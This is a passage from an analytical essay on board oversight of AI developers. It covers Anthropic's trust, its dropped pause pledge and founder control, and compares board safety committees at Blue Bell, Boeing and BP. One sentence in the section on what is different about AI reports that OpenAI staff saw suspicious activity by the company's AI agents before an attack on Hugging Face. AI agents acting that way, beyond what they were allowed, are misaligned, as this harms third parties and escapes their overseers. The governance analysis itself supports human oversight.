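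Staff also had a narrow way to reach the board. They could anonymously report that Anthropic had broken its own policy, and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to update the board on serious cases and general trends. The scientist's complaint would not fit this procedure, because he is claiming that the policy's biological threshold is too lax, not that anybody broke the policy. He would have to take that to his managers or hope that a director asked him.

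### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The best test so far of whether Anthropic's board can challenge the founders' policy came in February 2026, when the company replaced most of it. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now pause or delay models only in narrower circumstances, chiefly if it believed it was well ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

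Under version 2.2, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, also had to propose any amendment. Both were founders. The board, which included two founders, had to consult the trust when approving a change, but the trustees could not veto it.

Holden Karnofsky, a member of Anthropic's staff, wrote on the day of the announcement that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had led the development of the new version. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. Their marriage would not affect any outside director's independence under stock-exchange rules, but it gave her a personal reason to think well of the proposal. There appears to be no public account of whether she took part in the vote.

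Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not reach the highest levels of security without help from governments. Karnofsky added that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, because staff had to satisfy the policy's wording when other work would have reduced risk more.

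These are serious arguments, and the last one is hard for an outsider to judge. But a pledge to pause only matters when a company has competitors, since without them it would lose little by waiting, and Anthropic's founders knew in 2023 that they had competitors. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *TIME* he was concerned that danger might now grow gradually, without any single moment that triggered an alarm. A director could at least ask the simple question of whether the model had crossed one of the old thresholds. Under the new version, she has to judge whether the company's overall argument about risk is good enough, which takes much more expertise.

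In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. A good risk report could help directors because it covers how the company's models and safeguards work together, while a test report covers one model at a time. But if Anthropic releases three models between reports, a director may find a weakness only after a decision that nobody can reverse. Directors would also need the evidence behind each release.

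No public record appears to show any director or trustee objecting to version 3.0, but one of them might have objected privately and secured changes to a draft. The trust was in a weaker position in February than it is now. The directors it appointed became a majority only in April, when Narasimhan joined, so in February they could not have outvoted the rest of the board. Liddell joined in February and could have had only days to study the revision. Narasimhan had no part in the revision, so he has the least reason of any committee member to defend it.

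The episode only partly fits the theories about authorship, because founders who had approved the original policy pushed to replace it, as did an employee who had publicly promoted such commitments before joining Anthropic. But the main change freed the company from an obligation that could have cost it billions of dollars, so admitting a mistake was embarrassing but brought a large benefit. A better test would be a revision that the policy's authors proposed and that made releases slower or more expensive.

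Anthropic has kept to this reasoning since. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the October filing as meaning that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up AI development. A director who asked for a unilateral delay would have to argue against both the scaling policy and the business plan investors had just backed.

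### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that bodies like the trust can be too timid, as critics usually worry, but may also go too far. Their members gain nothing by pursuing their mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares, which can make them timid. But nobody can hold them to account and they lose no money if the company suffers, so they may also overreach and, in the worst case, harm both the investors and their own cause.

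Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel.

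Several American states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever fought in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The directors' attempt to end sales in Israel and the territories it controls led Unilever, in 2022, to give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025.

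Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in the same category. They suggest the firing may have made OpenAI less safe, partly because some of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left to start competing companies.

Two failures are not much evidence, although Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever had guardians who could override investors. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for about twenty years before it failed, so it could equally be called a long success that ended very badly. The harm to safety at OpenAI is harder to establish, because the company lost some cautious people in the crisis but its directors have since gained the power to delay releases.

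In both cases, the directors took a drastic public step that the other side could reverse. The directors of Ben & Jerry's didn't control the Israeli business, and OpenAI's directors couldn't make the staff stay. Under a safety framework, asking for another month of tests on a biological threshold is a much smaller step, and few investors or employees would revolt over it. So Fried and Reiter's argument seems strongest against directors who dismiss a chief executive without preparing for the reaction. It applies less to directors who regularly ask for delays, as OpenAI's committee has done.

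### Who can end the trust now?

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because it includes what they call a kill switch. A large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers described this as a failsafe and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter expect the switch to discourage trustees and directors from going too far, and to let investors remove them if they do.

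The threat of shareholder action could also discourage reasonable challenges, though probably not all equally. Thousands of shareholders would have to care enough to act together, and most would not act over a release delayed by three weeks. They might act if directors cancelled the company's most valuable model, the kind of decision where a safety committee would matter most.

In June, Fortune (2026) described the switch as belonging to a supermajority of Anthropic's investors. It was never easy for outsiders to examine. Before Anthropic went public, loops could not find this power in the company's certificate of incorporation, which required the trust's consent to convert its special share. He concluded that the power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

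The power to overrule the trust seems to have survived the flotation, mainly in the hands of insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This would also explain why Anthropic created a class of shares that lets employees vote only on certain matters. If he is right, the risk of being overruled now comes less from outside investors than Fried and Reiter assumed, and more from the founders, whose policy the trust is supposed to check.

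Founder LLC holds 50.1% of general votes, so outside investors can't win any ordinary shareholder vote that the founders oppose. A supermajority requirement would help the founders less than a simple majority, but it would still favour them. If ending the trust took 75% of general votes, for example, outside investors could never reach that threshold without the founders. The founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the remaining votes, and they own many Class A shares themselves.

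A hedge fund that disliked a delay could not threaten to abolish the trust, which helps a director who wants to challenge the scaling policy. In a serious dispute, though, the founders could raise the possibility themselves, and the employees would decide the outcome. Most of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to support the trust, since many joined because they were worried about AI. But they also own shares that would lose value in a long dispute, and most of them work for the founders.

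CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, relaying a report by The Information, stated in September that the founders' control would continue as long as three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares. Once that control ends, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to the Reuters report. Companies once used such staggered terms to fend off takeovers, because a buyer could replace only a third of the board each year. Staggered terms would equally protect a director who delayed a release and one who never asked a question.

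### Is the trust too weak?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post from before the flotation, raised a different worry, that the trust's founding agreement could leave it with little real power even if nobody had intended that. The trust has to be able to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and OpenAI's crisis had shown that written powers may not match real ones. The post is mainly about an agreement that its readers couldn't see, so it gives a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that the trust is weak.

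The filing has since publicly confirmed the trust's right to elect most of the directors. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on matters such as AI safety only to a limited extent, according to Head Topics.

Differing financial stakes make the imbalance worse. According to Financial Express, the revised prospectus lists each founder with more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options and other awards, worth roughly $20 billion at $83 a share. A delay that cut the share price by 1% would cost each founder about $200 million on paper, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The trustees would lose nothing, so they have no financial reason to oppose the delay, but they would also gain nothing from the long argument needed to secure it.

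The trustees' knowledge may be a bigger limitation. Anthropic wants them collectively to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. It lost one of the best-known AI safety researchers when Christiano left. Trustees can choose a good director without understanding a biological test, but they need to notice when a director they elected has stopped asking questions. A trustee who can't follow the subject might easily mistake a well-run meeting for one in which directors asked probing questions.

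The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so no shareholder or regulator can remove a complacent trustee. This shields the trustees from pressure but could also let them gradually favour people who get on with management.

Anthropic says it never meant the trust to run the company. The trustees influence it through the directors they choose and the advice they give. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's filing, which defends the founders' control by arguing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also says it wants flexibility in case circumstances change. Its argument has some merit, because the founders left OpenAI to build a company that took safety more seriously, and without their 50.1% investors less interested in safety would probably have had control. But protecting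 the mission from investors doesn't help a director who thinks the founders have set a threshold wrongly.

Anthropic has given the trustees one regular chance to speak in public. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it says will be the first in an annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. An annual commentary could be useful if the trustees reported how often directors asked for changes to the scaling policy and what happened to those requests. They could do this without revealing how anyone voted.

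The flotation has also put some outside pressure on the directors by making it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance its interests properly. They need 2% of the shares in a private company, but in a listed one $2 million worth is enough, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the flotation price. A fund worried about safety could afford that, but so could one that thought the directors cared about safety too much. Courts generally give directors wide discretion over how they balance these interests, and Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Directors therefore probably have little to fear in court if they hold back a model, but unfortunately the same applies if they approve one after a reasonable discussion.

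Resigning has become a stronger form of protest because Anthropic, as a listed company, must now disclose the disagreement when a director leaves over one. A trust-elected director who lost a vote on the biological threshold could resign, state her reasons, and make the dispute public within days. The trust could then elect someone who shared her view, unless her seat was the one that requires the nominating committee's consent.

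## Have board safety committees worked in other hazardous industries?

Directors of AI developers have seldom had to explain in public what they knew about a safety problem, but directors in older industries have had to more often, because investigators publish reports on fatal accidents and shareholders can go to court for board minutes. These records cover Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice-cream maker whose board had no regular way of learning about contamination; Boeing, which set up a board safety committee only after two crashes; and BP, which had such a committee for years before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded.

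### What Blue Bell's directors didn't hear

In 2015 health officials traced an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, to Blue Bell's ice cream. Eight people fell ill and three died. Blue Bell recalled everything it made, shut its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors, and Delaware's chief justice, Leo Strine (2019), set out the allegations in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The court had to accept them as true at that stage, though many came from the company's own minutes.

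Inspectors had reported problems at the plants since 2009, such as condensation dripping into cartons. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

| Date | What managers knew | What the board minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More listeria, and three coliform counts far above legal limits | A brief discussion of two plants and a "good report" from an environmental regulator |
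| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests during the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | Regulators were looking into the recall, and more information would follow |

Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and Greg Bridges, the head of operations and a member of Kruse's family, decided what the directors heard. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. So the directors did not question the safety procedures or whether staff followed them. After a second recall in March, they passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his managers.

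Better reports might not have been enough, because many of the directors were long-serving employees or otherwise close to the Kruse family. In February 2016 the board voted to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, both of which Kruse held. He threatened to resign as chief executive, and all but two directors then voted to give him both jobs back.

### A duty to try

In 1996, Delaware's Court of Chancery described directors' duty to oversee a company in a case about Caremark, a health-care company. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to important problems, and must then monitor it. They breach this duty if they set up no system at all or consciously fail to monitor the one they have.

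In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a board's oversight effort must cover the company's central compliance risks. Blue Bell sells almost only ice cream, so those risks include food safety. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals, inspections and occasional audits, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court answered that complying with routine regulations did not show that the board had its own oversight system. It also found the managers' reports insufficient, because managers at any company probably discuss some operational matter at every board meeting. The court let the case proceed, and the parties settled in 2020 for $60 million.

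Directors are more likely to be held liable under this duty for having no system than for having a poor one, because liability depends on bad faith. Most large Delaware companies protect their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so a shareholder has to show that they did not honestly try. Minutes that never mention food safety are good evidence of that, while minutes that record a committee, regular reports or an outside auditor suggest that the directors did try, even if the reports were bad. Strine says such lawsuits usually fail for this reason. For example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors even though the company's actions had led to customers' deaths. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders' real complaint was that it should have been better.

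The courts have a sensible reason for this restraint. After a disaster, anyone can describe the report that would have prevented it, and judges who relied on hindsight would often punish directors for bad luck. But the rule does little to encourage the kind of challenge that the scientist in the opening case needs. The members of his company's safety committee would probably satisfy Delaware law by receiving a quarterly report on tests with novices, even if they never asked why nobody had tested trained biologists.

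The duty may also encourage paperwork. After a later ruling against Boeing's directors, the law firm Weil Gotshal advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could produce to shareholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). Good records help a board follow up on problems, but a committee can keep them even if no one raises objections at its meetings.

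### Boeing before and after the crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Boeing's shareholders sued, and the Court of Chancery let their main claim against the directors proceed in September 2021. As in the Blue Bell case, the judge took the allegations as true. Before the crashes, no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on financial risk. No procedure required managers to report safety problems to the directors, and the occasional reports they did make were mostly favourable. According to JD Supra, the shareholders also accused the board of a misplaced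 focus on rapid production.

Boeing's directors knew about the first crash, but much of what they knew about its cause came from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who assured them that the aircraft was safe. He invited them to an optional call in November, and the board first formally discussed the crash at its regular December meeting. In February it decided to put off any investigation of its own while regulators carried out theirs. The important question was why Boeing's safety system had allowed one faulty sensor to trigger the software. The judge found it reasonable to infer that the directors had treated the crash mainly as a publicity problem and a legal risk.

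The ruling therefore covered both ways of breaching the duty. The directors had allegedly set up no system for hearing about aircraft safety and then ignored an obvious warning. They settled without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million.

In April 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board asked four directors, led by the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, to review how the company designed and built aircraft. All four had been on the board when Boeing delivered the first MAX in 2017, so they were reviewing a system they had been responsible for overseeing. They still recommended large changes. Boeing had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business managers, re-examined its assumptions about how pilots respond to emergencies, and created a new safety organisation. It also made the board's safety committee permanent. The head of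 the new organisation reported to this committee as well as to the chief engineer, which gave directors a source of information besides the chief executive.

This shows that directors with a stake in a system can help to change it, at least after 346 deaths and a worldwide grounding of the aircraft. But they had not designed the software, so the episode is limited evidence of how directors treat their own work. It also fits the earlier prediction that people accept changes to their own work when the need is overwhelming but resist moderate changes.

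On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Boeing's workers had opened it for a repair and kept no record of it. The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. A separate expert panel, appointed by the aviation regulator after the earlier crashes, reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently. It also found that some employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

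The board's safety committee had existed for more than four years by then, and its remit covered manufacturing as well as design. It could not have learned about those particular bolts from records, because no record existed. But Boeing had publicly disclosed two other manufacturing defects in the 737 MAX in 2023, so the directors had good reason to ask whether its quality checks worked. They may well have asked, but outsiders can't tell because Boeing does not publish the committee's minutes. The accident shows that a committee and a direct reporting line did not ensure that problems on the factory floor were fixed. We can't tell from it how many other problems the committee caught.

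### BP had a committee and the wrong measurements

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels", as EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reported. BP's board already had an ethics and environment committee, but the CSB concluded that no director was responsible for checking how well the company prevented major accidents. It recommended that BP add a director with expertise in process safety, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

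Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and large releases of dangerous materials. A company can be bad at this even when it is good at personal safety, which means preventing ordinary injuries such as falls. In 2007 a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken declining injury rates at its American refineries for good process safety. BP's board then appointed Duane Wilson, a panel member from outside BP's management, to report to its safety committee on whether the refineries were carrying out the panel's recommendations.

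But Wilson's assignment did not cover offshore drilling. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people and injuring 17. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That record was accurate, but it did not measure the risk of a blowout.

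The third volume of the CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP's corporate policies still focused on production, personal safety and lagging indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, whereas leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, can give some warning before harm occurs. BP had built a stronger system for managing risk after Texas City but had not applied it effectively at Macondo, and it had not used its process for assessing major accident risk there at all. Insurance Journal (2012) reported the CSB's earlier conclusion that BP, Transocean, industry associations and the regulator had all failed to learn important lessons from Texas City.

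This could happen without anyone hiding anything from BP's directors. Managers filtered what reached the board partly by choosing what to measure, and those measurements could look reassuring while the risk of a blowout grew. The committee had an outside check on whether refineries carried out the Baker panel's advice. To protect the rig, committee members would have had to ask whether BP was repeating elsewhere the mistake it had made at its refineries. No public minutes show whether anyone asked, but the agency's findings suggest that, if they did, BP had not acted on the question effectively by 2010.

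In November 2010, seven months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP appointed Frank "Skip" Bowman to its board. He had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel. After the US Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, BP took more than three years to appoint someone with both his expertise and his willingness to criticise the company.

The CSB later wrote guidance for boards of offshore oil companies, after the offshore regulator declined to, believing it lacked the authority. The CSB recommends that at least one director have the training to assess process-safety information, and that a "board champion" raise the subject at every meeting. It also recommends monthly briefings, prompt reports of incidents and regular site visits, and says boards should make sure the company checks whether its written policies match what workers do. These recommendations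 would give directors more than injury rates to question. But a champion who leads the board's safety work for several years could come to see it as her own and become less willing to question it.

### Do companies with strong committees fail less often?

The best statistical evidence comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored about 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if it had a risk committee that met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

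Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better results and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, meaning their shares lost less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, higher scores were also followed by lower tail risk and higher returns on assets. The study compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences in how cautious banks are can't easily explain the result. But a bank that became more cautious might have strengthened its risk department and made safer loans at the same time. Most of the score also concerned the chief risk officer, so the study provides only indirect evidence about committees of directors.

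Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid reported in 2012 that banks did better in the financial crisis if their chief risk officer answered directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Boeing had a similar arrangement after the 737 MAX crashes, when the head of its new safety organisation reported partly to directors.

Evidence on safety committees is much thinner, and few if any published studies seem to link them directly to accident or recall rates. The closest studies concern other board features or other outcomes. In a 2009 paper, Pascual Berrone and Luis Gomez-Mejia studied 469 American companies in polluting industries. Those with an environmental committee and an explicit environmental pay policy did not reward chief executives more for environmental performance than other companies did. The researchers concluded that these arrangements were largely symbolic.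 A committee might still reduce pollution without changing anyone's pay.

Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues studied 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with at least one woman on the board announced recalls of the most dangerous products 28 days sooner, a 35% shorter delay. They also made more recalls of products with minor defects. This suggests that a board's make-up can affect how a company responds to danger, but better-run companies may have been more likely to appoint women. A low number of recalls is not proof of safety, since a company can keep the number low by leaving defective products on sale.

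Any study of safety committees faces a serious selection problem, because companies often create them after accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 companies do dangerous work and each has a 10% chance of a serious accident in a year, while another 80 do safer work and each has a 2% chance. Only the 20 dangerous companies set up committees, which reduce their risk to 7%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that companies with committees had 3.5 times the accident rate of the others, even though the committees had cut their companies' risk by 30%.

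Comparing the dangerous companies before and after they set up committees could mislead in the opposite direction. Even without a committee, such a company has a 73% chance of getting through the next three years without an accident, so a useless committee set up just after an accident would usually appear to have worked. The useful committee in the example would raise that chance only to about 80%, too small a difference to detect by watching one company.

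All three cases come from a public record that is heavily skewed toward failures, because investigators rarely write long reports on accidents that a committee prevented. Blue Bell and Boeing still provide fairly good evidence that directors can't rely on managers to volunteer bad news. BP and the door plug show that a safety committee doesn't remove the danger, but they don't show how much a committee reduces it.

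### What is different about AI

AI developers have had far fewer serious accidents than airlines or food companies, so their directors have less evidence about which warnings matter. Blue Bell's directors could have studied a long history of outbreaks to learn how listeria spreads through a plant. OpenAI staff saw suspicious activity by the company's agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody had years of similar cases to judge how worrying it was. Minor incidents and near misses may therefore be more useful to an AI developer's safety committee than to an airline's.

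Hazards also change faster at AI developers. Listeria in an ice-cream plant is much the same problem as it was 20 years ago, so a director who learns about it once can use that knowledge for a long time. BP's directors had years to notice that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of explosions. An AI model, however, may gain an ability between two board meetings that makes last year's tests nearly useless. A safety committee could therefore have the right measurements when it approves a framework and the wrong ones a few months later, even if staff follow every procedure.

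AI also lacks a settled standard of safety. Food companies have legal limits on bacteria, and aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a new design. Those rules can be wrong or badly enforced, as the 737 MAX showed, but people outside the company largely write them. AI developers still set most of the thresholds for their own models, so directors who ask only whether staff complied leave the most important judgement to management. A Blue Bell director who saw a coliform count far above the legal limit would have needed no scientific training to know that something was wrong, but the directors who hear the scientist's complaint can compare his finding only with a limit their own company set.

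## Which arrangements could keep directors able to criticise and revise a framework?

A director may fail to question a threshold because she wrote it, because she defers to management, or because she doesn't know what the tests left out. Most remedies address one of these problems, and some make another worse. For example, barring a director from reviewing a biological threshold she wrote could exclude the only board member who knows that no test was run with biologists.

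### Separating designers from reviewers

If directors helped write a framework, the obvious remedy is to have somebody else judge it. The best evidence comes from banks, where a manager who approves a loan may later have to decide whether to admit that it has gone bad. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. The departure of senior managers predicted both larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs of bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures, so it seems unlikely that the banks were simply dismissing managers whose loans had failed. But a bank's owners might decide to recognise bad loans and then replace the managers to carry this out, in which case the provisions and write-offs would result from the owners' decision rather than the new managers' judgement.

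A retirement rule in India avoids much of this difficulty. Chief executives of the country's government-controlled banks must leave at 60 whatever their results, and 11 of the 27 banks changed chief executive under this rule during the global financial crisis. At the time, the central bank let banks ease the terms of troubled loans without recording a loss. Tantri (2025), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, looked at companies whose earnings hadn't covered their interest payments even before the crisis. Banks with a new chief executive were 28.9% less likely to lend to such a company in a given quarter, a fall of 1.1 percentage points. They were also 29.6% less likely to ease the terms of its existing loans.

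Two of Tantri's other findings count against the possibility that the longer-serving chief executives knew their borrowers better and had good reasons to support them. When the central bank later sent in auditors, the gap between the auditors' loss estimates and the banks' own was wider where the chief executive had stayed. Companies that borrowed from those banks also increased their investment less.

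New reviewers have their own reasons to err. A new chief executive can report large losses, blame the predecessor and make later results look better, which researchers call a "big bath". A new director could similarly tighten a threshold just to look vigilant. Tantri also found that new chief executives behaved much like old ones in normal times, and that those at banks short of capital also delayed reporting losses, since admitting them could have threatened the bank's survival. A new reviewer may therefore help most after a shock, and help little if admitting a problem could threaten the company's survival.

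People may also become more candid when they merely expect a successor to check their work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended companies for loans and then rated their risk every month from 1 to 5. The bank's policy was to move a company to a new officer after about three years.

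During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same companies, and worse at predicting defaults. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when officers expected to hand over, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The pattern was stronger among officers who had originated more loans, the study's closest parallel to having written a threshold.

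The loan officers had good reason to report bad news themselves before they handed over. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. Bad news that her successor uncovered hurt her career two to four times as much, while the successor suffered nothing for reporting it within six months. When a board adopts a threshold, it could similarly announce who will review it and when, and praise the people who wrote it if they correct their own mistakes before the review. The effect on directors might be weak, though. Rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of the loan officers, presumably because their reputations were settled, and many outside directors are also late in their careers.

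Handing work over also loses knowledge. Drexler and Schoar found in *Do Relationships Matter?* that borrowers whose loan officers were on leave were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments or default, although the harm was smaller when the bank expected the change. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025) concluded in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* that high staff turnover made banks worse at producing information and increased their risk. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested separating first and later decisions in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it. All of this research concerns managers and their staff, so it can only suggest what might happen on a board.

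A director who helped draft the threshold could give evidence on a proposed change without voting on it, so that the board keeps much of her knowledge. She would write down what she remembers about the threshold, including the test that the group dropped, and answer questions before anyone discusses the change. She would then leave the room, and directors who hadn't drafted the threshold would decide. The job of reviewer could pass to another director every three years or so, with a few months of overlap. American law similarly requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years.

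Any rule that bars directors from reviewing their own work has to be narrow, because boards are small. Four of the five members of OpenAI's safety committee recommended parts of the system they now oversee. If they could not review anything they had helped to shape, the fifth member, Paul Christiano, would have to review it alone. A rule that covered only thresholds a director had drafted and releases she had cleared would leave more people available for routine revisions, though it might still exclude those four after an accident.

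### Forcing revision by rule

An author's attachment to a threshold matters less if the board must reopen it by a set date, since nobody then has to accuse a colleague of a mistake to start the discussion. Directors could make each threshold expire, say 18 months after adoption, and bar the company from releasing a more capable model until they had renewed or replaced it.

In the earlier illustration, a loss-averse author rejected a revision worth 10 units of safety because she would lose 6 units of credibility. If everyone expects thresholds to change when they expire, changing one should damage her credibility less. Once the loss falls below about 4.4 units, she supports the revision, even though she is as loss-averse as before.

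Governments have had mixed results with expiry dates. In 1976 Colorado passed a "sunset" law that would close state agencies unless legislators renewed them, and many other states copied it. Legislators renewed most of the agencies, and some states later dropped their laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. A safety committee that renewed every threshold in one afternoon would gain nothing from expiry dates. It might do better to stagger them so that one or two thresholds come up for renewal each quarter.

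A trigger commits the board to act on a certain kind of evidence before anyone knows whose work that evidence will call into question. For example, directors could promise to reconsider the biological threshold within 30 days if a test showed that a model below it saved trained biologists more than two weeks. The scientist would then only have to show that his finding met that description. Laboratory evidence gives the idea some support. In experiments that Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin published in 1979, setting a limit beforehand could reduce how much people put into a failing course of action. But directors can write specific triggers only for dangers they have thought of. Google's more general trigger lets Google decide what counts as "reasonable grounds" for a review.

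Publishing the reasons for a revision would help outsiders tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment. All twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues rated scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders often had no clear baseline for measuring a change. Anthropic explained why it dropped its pledge to pause, so critics could at least dispute its reasons.

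A board could go further and make its framework harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by requiring a larger majority to loosen it. But a director may hesitate to tighten a threshold if she knows the change will be hard to undo. Strict rules can also be mistaken. Karnofsky, for example, has complained that Anthropic's old requirements distorted its safety work.

### Organising dissent

Rules about revision don't help much if directors doubt management's view and keep quiet. A board can assign someone to attack a proposal, which researchers call devil's advocacy. It can also use dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan from opposite assumptions and then debate the two plans. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus in a 1986 laboratory experiment. Both led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical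 inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out good assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again, which could matter to a board whose members have to work together for years.

In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy worked better than taking an expert's advice alone. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. A committee that hears one recommendation from the testing staff is in much the same position as the participants who received only the expert's advice.

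People who sincerely disagree seem more useful than people assigned to argue a view they don't hold. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reported an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups contained a member who preferred a different option from the start, and some used devil's advocacy. Genuine disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

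A board can't order a director to disagree sincerely, but it can find out whether one already does. Before any discussion, directors could write down anonymously whether they think the biological threshold is too lax. In the earlier example, the retired hospital executive kept quiet because he greatly underestimated how many colleagues shared his doubts. A count of the written answers would correct him within minutes and cost almost nothing. (It would not work on a committee of two like Anthropic's, where each member would know what the other had written.)

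### Giving directors their own information

Directors who are willing to object still need to know what happened in the tests. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes an internal team that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. The team could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Auditors often compare what staff planned with what they did, so the team would have had a reasonable chance of finding the dropped test with biologists.

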